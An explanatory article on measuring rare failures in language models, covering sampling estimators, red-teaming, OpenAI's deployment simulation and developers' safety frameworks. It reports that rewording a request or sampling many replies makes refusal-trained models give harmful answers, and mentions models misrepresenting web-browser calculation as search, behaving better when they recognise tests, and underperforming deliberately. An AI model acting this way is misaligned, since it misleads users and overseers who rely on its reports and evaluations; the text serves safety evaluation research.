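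Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests and examined the errors. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and estimated the probability as zero. The older internal method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Their own method approaches the rare outcome in stages. If one in ten internal states passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, the chance of passing seven stages is one in 10 million. This staged method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. It usually performed better when high and low errors counted equally, while the older internal method did better when low estimates were penalised much more heavily. A developer with a cheap remedy should therefore prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

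A team at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since tried to avoid sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate how a whole distribution of inputs changes as it passes through each layer of a network. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. But it was tested on untrained networks with random weights, so the result is only a first step towards doing this for a language model.

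### Results on larger models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to models that people actually use. The researchers first sent 313 harmful requests to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful reply.

| Model | When the model always picked its likeliest next word | At least once in 10,000 random replies |
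|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models look equally safe in the first column but differ by 10 percentage points in the second. Angell and colleagues avoided sampling 10,000 replies to every request by altering a copy of each model to give harmful replies more often, sampling from the copy, and correcting the results for the alteration. This method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

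The estimates also showed that testing only one wording of a request can miss a large risk. Rewording one request without changing its meaning raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Angell and colleagues then used their estimates in the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues. Using 30 per cent of a set of reworded requests, they could predict fairly well how risky the worst of the rest would be. Their method requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and relies on a second model to judge which replies are harmful.

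A method that is accurate on average can still mislead someone who uses it only once. Liu and colleagues studied a small story-writing model whose chance of producing a toxic story from a certain opening was about 1 in 80,000, a reference figure estimated from more than a million samples. Their method pauses while the model is writing, copies the drafts that seem more likely to end in the rare outcome, drops some of the others and adjusts how much each draft counts to compensate. With 14,336 samples, one version's average over 40 runs was within about 4 per cent of the reference figure. But the spread between runs was larger than the probability itself, as it was for Angell and colleagues' method. A version that chose drafts by how toxic they already looked was less efficient than plain sampling.

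### Random and targeted testing

Most developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A successful attempt proves that a failure is possible but gives little idea of how often it will happen. Suppose testers write 10,000 prompts and 50 of them cause a failure. A model used a billion times a day will fail about five times daily if one real prompt in a million resembles theirs, and about 50,000 times if one in a hundred does.

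Jones and colleagues note that targeted searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. However, how often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters less when the danger comes from malicious users, because someone who finds a prompt that causes the failure can reuse it and share it.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to find failures and also estimate how probable they are. They generate prompts at random from a fixed artificial source and move in stages towards those with the worst results. With as few as 200 evaluations, they could estimate how often a model would produce extremely long replies. Their method doesn't need access to a model's weights, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But real users don't write prompts like these, and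 they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

OpenAI makes its tests more like real use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company removes the last reply from each conversation and has the new model write another. Automated graders count the bad replies to predict how often they will occur, and the company compares these predictions with the real rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

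The predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that caused trouble before. In the categories where OpenAI could compare the two methods, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of substantial changes in misbehaviour rates between models 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the usual test. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

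Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and so behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of the simulated conversations and about the same share of the real ones.

Simulating a model's deployment before release can't find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. It recommends targeted tests for severe risks rarer than that, and simulation for learning what will commonly go wrong.

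### Which severe risks developers look for

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which severe risks they test for. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has five criteria for tracking a risk closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either too sudden or too permanent to fix afterwards. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three areas that met the criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

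The last criterion matches the argument for searching, since a company can safely wait and react to a harm it can reverse. The requirement that a risk be measurable keeps the tests meaningful, but it is harder to defend because a danger nobody can measure yet may be the one that most needs research. OpenAI partly addressed this with a second list of risks to study, including models that deliberately underperform in tests.

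The thresholds in these frameworks are mostly based on what a model can do rather than how often it will do harm. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and during development of a "Critical" model, which could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind identifies ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum ability it would need to play a part in them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction. This put the burden on showing that the model was safe, as strong versions of the precautionary principle do.

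New categories can come from experts or from tests. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In its simulations, OpenAI uses an automated audit to look for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and staff add anything important to the list before they estimate rates. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour in the study, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would notice a rare one.

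### Whether the effort matches the stakes

Thirty million tests equal about 43 minutes of traffic for a model used a billion times a day. The 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study, counting one reply in each, equal about 45 seconds of ChatGPT's reported traffic. By this measure, large developers have the resources to look for much rarer failures than they do.

Checking the replies costs more than generating them. OpenAI's graders were reasoning models set to high effort. Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, 30 million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms along with three real failures. At five minutes each, one person could review them in about six weeks. That much work is reasonable for finding a severe danger, but not for every minor fault.

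How much testing is worthwhile depends mainly on the harm each failure does. Suppose a new model will be used a billion times a day and has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a fixable fault that causes a failure once in 10 million uses. Running thirty million tests at one cent each, including grading, costs $300,000. If each failure does $10 of damage, the expected loss is $100 a day, and the tests would take about eight years to pay for themselves. It would be cheaper to release the model and fix the fault when users report it. At $100,000 of damage per failure, the expected loss rises to $1 million a day, and the tests pay for themselves within eight hours.

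More random tests would not be enough for the worst cases. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying old conversations, however many, may never prompt a danger that comes from a model's new abilities, so they want developers to invest in other methods as well. Angell and colleagues argue that safety tests should cover both rare prompts and rare replies, which a test with one reply per prompt can't do. However, Parulekar and Liu warn that estimates that are too high cause false alarms and draw auditors away from other problems.

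Outsiders have more trouble checking whether a company has done enough, because they usually lack the model's weights and its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models behaved better 64 per cent of the time.
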